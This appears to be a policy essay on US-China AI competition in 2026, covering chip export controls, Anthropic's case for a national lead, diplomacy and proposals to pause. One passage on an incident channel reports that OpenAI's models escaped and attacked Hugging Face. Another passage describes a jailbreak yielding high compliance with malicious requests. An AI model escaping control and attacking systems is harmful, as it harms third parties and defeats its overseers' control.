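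Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese talent, distillation, smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. In 2025 Amodei argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion. American prosecutors have since charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

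Export controls would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, so the company has a commercial reason to support them. But it has given up some business for the same policy. Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate that Anthropic had stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in China or other restricted countries.

### Does a national lead become safety time?

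A company decides how long to test by looking at its nearest competitor. For Anthropic in early November 2026, that was OpenAI, which was only two and a half months behind. That gap would have been the same even if export controls had doubled the lead over China.

American companies appear to have used little of the national lead for safety since 2023. The lead averaged seven months, but some outside testers got less than a week to test models. OpenAI hurried ChatGPT and GPT-5.2 at least partly because of American competitors. R1 is the main case in which a Chinese company made an American one hurry. The longest planned delay is Anthropic's six weeks, about a fifth of the average lead over China, and it applies only to Anthropic.

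Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), sees Anthropic and OpenAI as caught in a prisoner's dilemma that investors make harder to escape. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after their leaders called for a slowdown. Keeping chips from China doesn't change the dilemma between the two companies or the pressure from investors.

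Amodei's argument allows for racing among American companies, because its last step is a common set of rules for companies in democracies. By December 2026, the United States had tightened its chip controls but had no law on the pace of development. Without one, the controls mostly protect a lead that American companies use to race each other. Amodei and Hassabis could not settle the pace between themselves, because OpenAI, Meta and xAI would also have to agree, and antitrust law might forbid such an agreement.

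The national lead would be more useful if Congress did act, because it is a reply to the objection that China would overtake a regulated American industry. Lifland estimates that the waiting periods Amodei proposes would cause delays of two to five months, which could leave as little as two months of a seven-month lead.

A large lead can also become an argument against slowing down. On 26 September Trump said that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He accused people who wanted brakes of trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". Unlike Amodei, who sees the lead as time to use for safety, Trump sees it as something to keep. His position is closer to that of the firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which profits from its lead every day and loses it by pausing.

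The Manhattan Project suggests that developers may not become more cautious when a feared rival drops out. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near one, but the project continued, tested a bomb in July 1945 and supplied the two that the United States dropped on Japan in August. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb, but hardly anyone followed him. Drawing on this history and his three years at OpenAI, Saunders argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that anyone who joins a race should write down in advance the conditions for leaving it, such as a lead so large that there is no need to go faster. The comparison is imperfect because the United States was still at war with Japan, which gave the project a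 new purpose. But AI companies would also have reasons to continue if China dropped out, since they would still be competing with each other and have investors to satisfy.

### Chip controls and diplomacy in late 2026

For years, American export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Alibaba and ByteDance could therefore train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, as Anthropic's paper notes, citing the Financial Times. A rule meant to close this gap took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

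Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). If doubling that time halved its progress, Moonshot would be in the bottom row of the table above. That is a big assumption, since each release might be a larger step, and other Chinese companies may have more chips. But if it is roughly right, the rule could do more to lengthen the American lead than any recent model release has. In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

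Diplomacy achieved less. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to continue talks about AI. But the US trade representative said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments", according to Mills (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*.

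An incident channel could still be useful. If an escaped American model attacked a Chinese company, as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Washington could use it to explain quickly that it hadn't ordered the attack. But the channel wouldn't give either side a reason to test for longer beforehand.

Trump ruled out closer cooperation immediately after the summit, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety around the time of the White House Accord, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). On 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

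Anthropic had predicted that a large American lead would make talks with China more productive by giving the United States more influence. So far the president has used the lead as a reason not to cooperate. Anthropic could fairly reply that it meant a lead longer than the current seven months. But if the president refuses to cooperate because of a seven-month lead, a 24-month lead seems unlikely to make cooperation more appealing.

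On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed another route, a "Manchester Compact" that Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China. The announcement by the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could eventually help the United States and China verify each other's claims. But the proposal would not limit the pace of AI development, and Trump had rejected global rules 11 days earlier.

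### China's stated position

Xi has asked for more cooperation than Trump has offered. At the White House he called for AI to remain "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). He repeated this in Shenzhen and urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, which was a complaint about export controls as well as a call for safety.

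Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and other leading Chinese researchers met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a joint statement on limits that no AI system should cross. One limit was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. American companies were debating how to regulate that kind of self-improvement two and a half years later.

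Chinese companies talk more about chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had brought out a Gatling gun.

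China's official interest in safety may be partly tactical, since a follower gains when the leader slows down. Goldstein thinks China wants safeguards mostly to reduce America's advantage. Chinese developers' safety record gives sceptics some support. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. CAISI found that when testers used a common jailbreak, a later version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

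But a self-serving proposal can still be worth accepting. The harder problem is how an agreement would affect the gap. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China won't agree to anything that keeps it in second place permanently. They think that to get a mutual deal, the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress. An agreement that let China catch up would probably be just as unacceptable to Washington. On Goldstein and Salib's view, export controls are useful mainly as something to trade away, but Amodei's plan would keep them.

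### Do export controls backfire?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Amodei replied that DeepSeek had not been much shorter of chips than American companies, so scarcity couldn't explain its innovations. Anthropic adds that finding more efficient methods takes a lot of computing power, so a country with fewer chips should find fewer such methods. Chinese executives' complaints suggest that the controls hurt China's progress more than they help it.

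The objection that controls encourage secrecy is stronger. A company that trains on smuggled chips has to hide them, and the more computing power China hides, the harder it is to tell how large the American lead is. Hidden chips also make an agreement harder, because inspectors would need to count chips that their owners can't admit to having. Anthropic notes that Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models private instead of letting anyone download them. This might make misuse harder, but it would also make the models' abilities harder to measure, and the United States could then overestimate Chinese AI as it once overestimated Soviet missiles.

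Saunders calls this racing one's own shadow. He thinks anyone who wants to race China should rely on people who track its data centre construction, not on the thought that China might be frightening. He fears an authoritarian state developing dangerous AI, but he is more afraid of both sides cutting corners.

### Is there a race at all?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race is partly rhetoric. He finds little evidence that China's government has a project to build superintelligence first, though American companies and politicians often claim that China is racing to do so. He points out that the government's policies concentrate on using AI throughout the economy. If Americans race because they believe China is racing, China may eventually start racing too.

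Anthropic's description of Chinese policy partly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, since the main programme it discusses, AI+, is about adopting AI in industry and government. But even without a national superintelligence project, Chinese competition limits how long American companies can wait, because DeepSeek and Moonshot are trying to build the best models they can and have stayed within months of the frontier. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is stronger against the claim that second place would be a catastrophe. If Beijing mainly wants productive factories, American companies could slow down by more than their lead without risking military defeat.

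Bauschard similarly objects that Amodei warns AI might escape human control, yet assumes when discussing China that it will obey whichever government builds it. Bauschard also doubts that a lead in models alone would bring military dominance, because drones need factories, minerals, energy and trained crews. If so, a short Chinese lead is less dangerous, but the case for an American lead is also weaker, since China would keep its industrial strength whatever happened to its models.

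### Could a large lead invite sabotage?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival build AI that could dominate it. The sabotage might start with spying, move on to secretly corrupting training runs, and end with attacks on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

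If they are right, the buffer is useful only up to a certain size. A six-month lead may worry Beijing, but a two-year lead, just as AI begins to improve itself, could convince Beijing that it has to act before the lead becomes permanent. Bauschard writes that such a lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that China might respond by moving against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Similarly, in Stafford and colleagues' race model, a hostile follower that expects to lose may gamble while it still can.

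Anthropic expects the reverse, that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression. It could be right about a lead that already exists, because attacking a much stronger country is dangerous. The risk is greatest while the lead is growing, when China can see it coming and still act against it. Export controls that work gradually over several years would lengthen that period.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by discouraging any country from rushing ahead. It might also make governments more cautious, since one that expected reckless projects to be attacked would have a reason to show that its own weren't reckless. But the threat deters only if each side can see what the other is doing and judge correctly when it has gone too far. A training run is easy to hide, and Beijing might think a developer that had paused for safety was secretly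 racing ahead.

### Pausing first

Some of Amodei's critics would use the lead to start negotiations. Lifland thinks no realistic lead over China would be long enough to make AI safe. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume work as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

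Pausing with a seven-month lead is less risky than it sounds, because two months of failed talks would still leave a lead of about five months, and perhaps more if Chinese developers had less to copy during the pause. The main danger is that talks would drag on while China caught up, so the American side would need to set a deadline in advance.

The most far-reaching proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would stop countries from building superintelligence until they could do it safely. Its supporters admit that the United States would have to give up its technological lead and that inspections might leak secrets, but they think that racing is more dangerous. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* similarly argues that coordination among democracies isn't enough for risks that affect every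 country, and that inspectors need methods designed for rivals who don't trust each other.

Governments could start developing those methods before they agree on a slowdown. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. The United States would give up almost none of its lead by doing this, and both countries would have a way to verify a pause if an accident ever made them want one.
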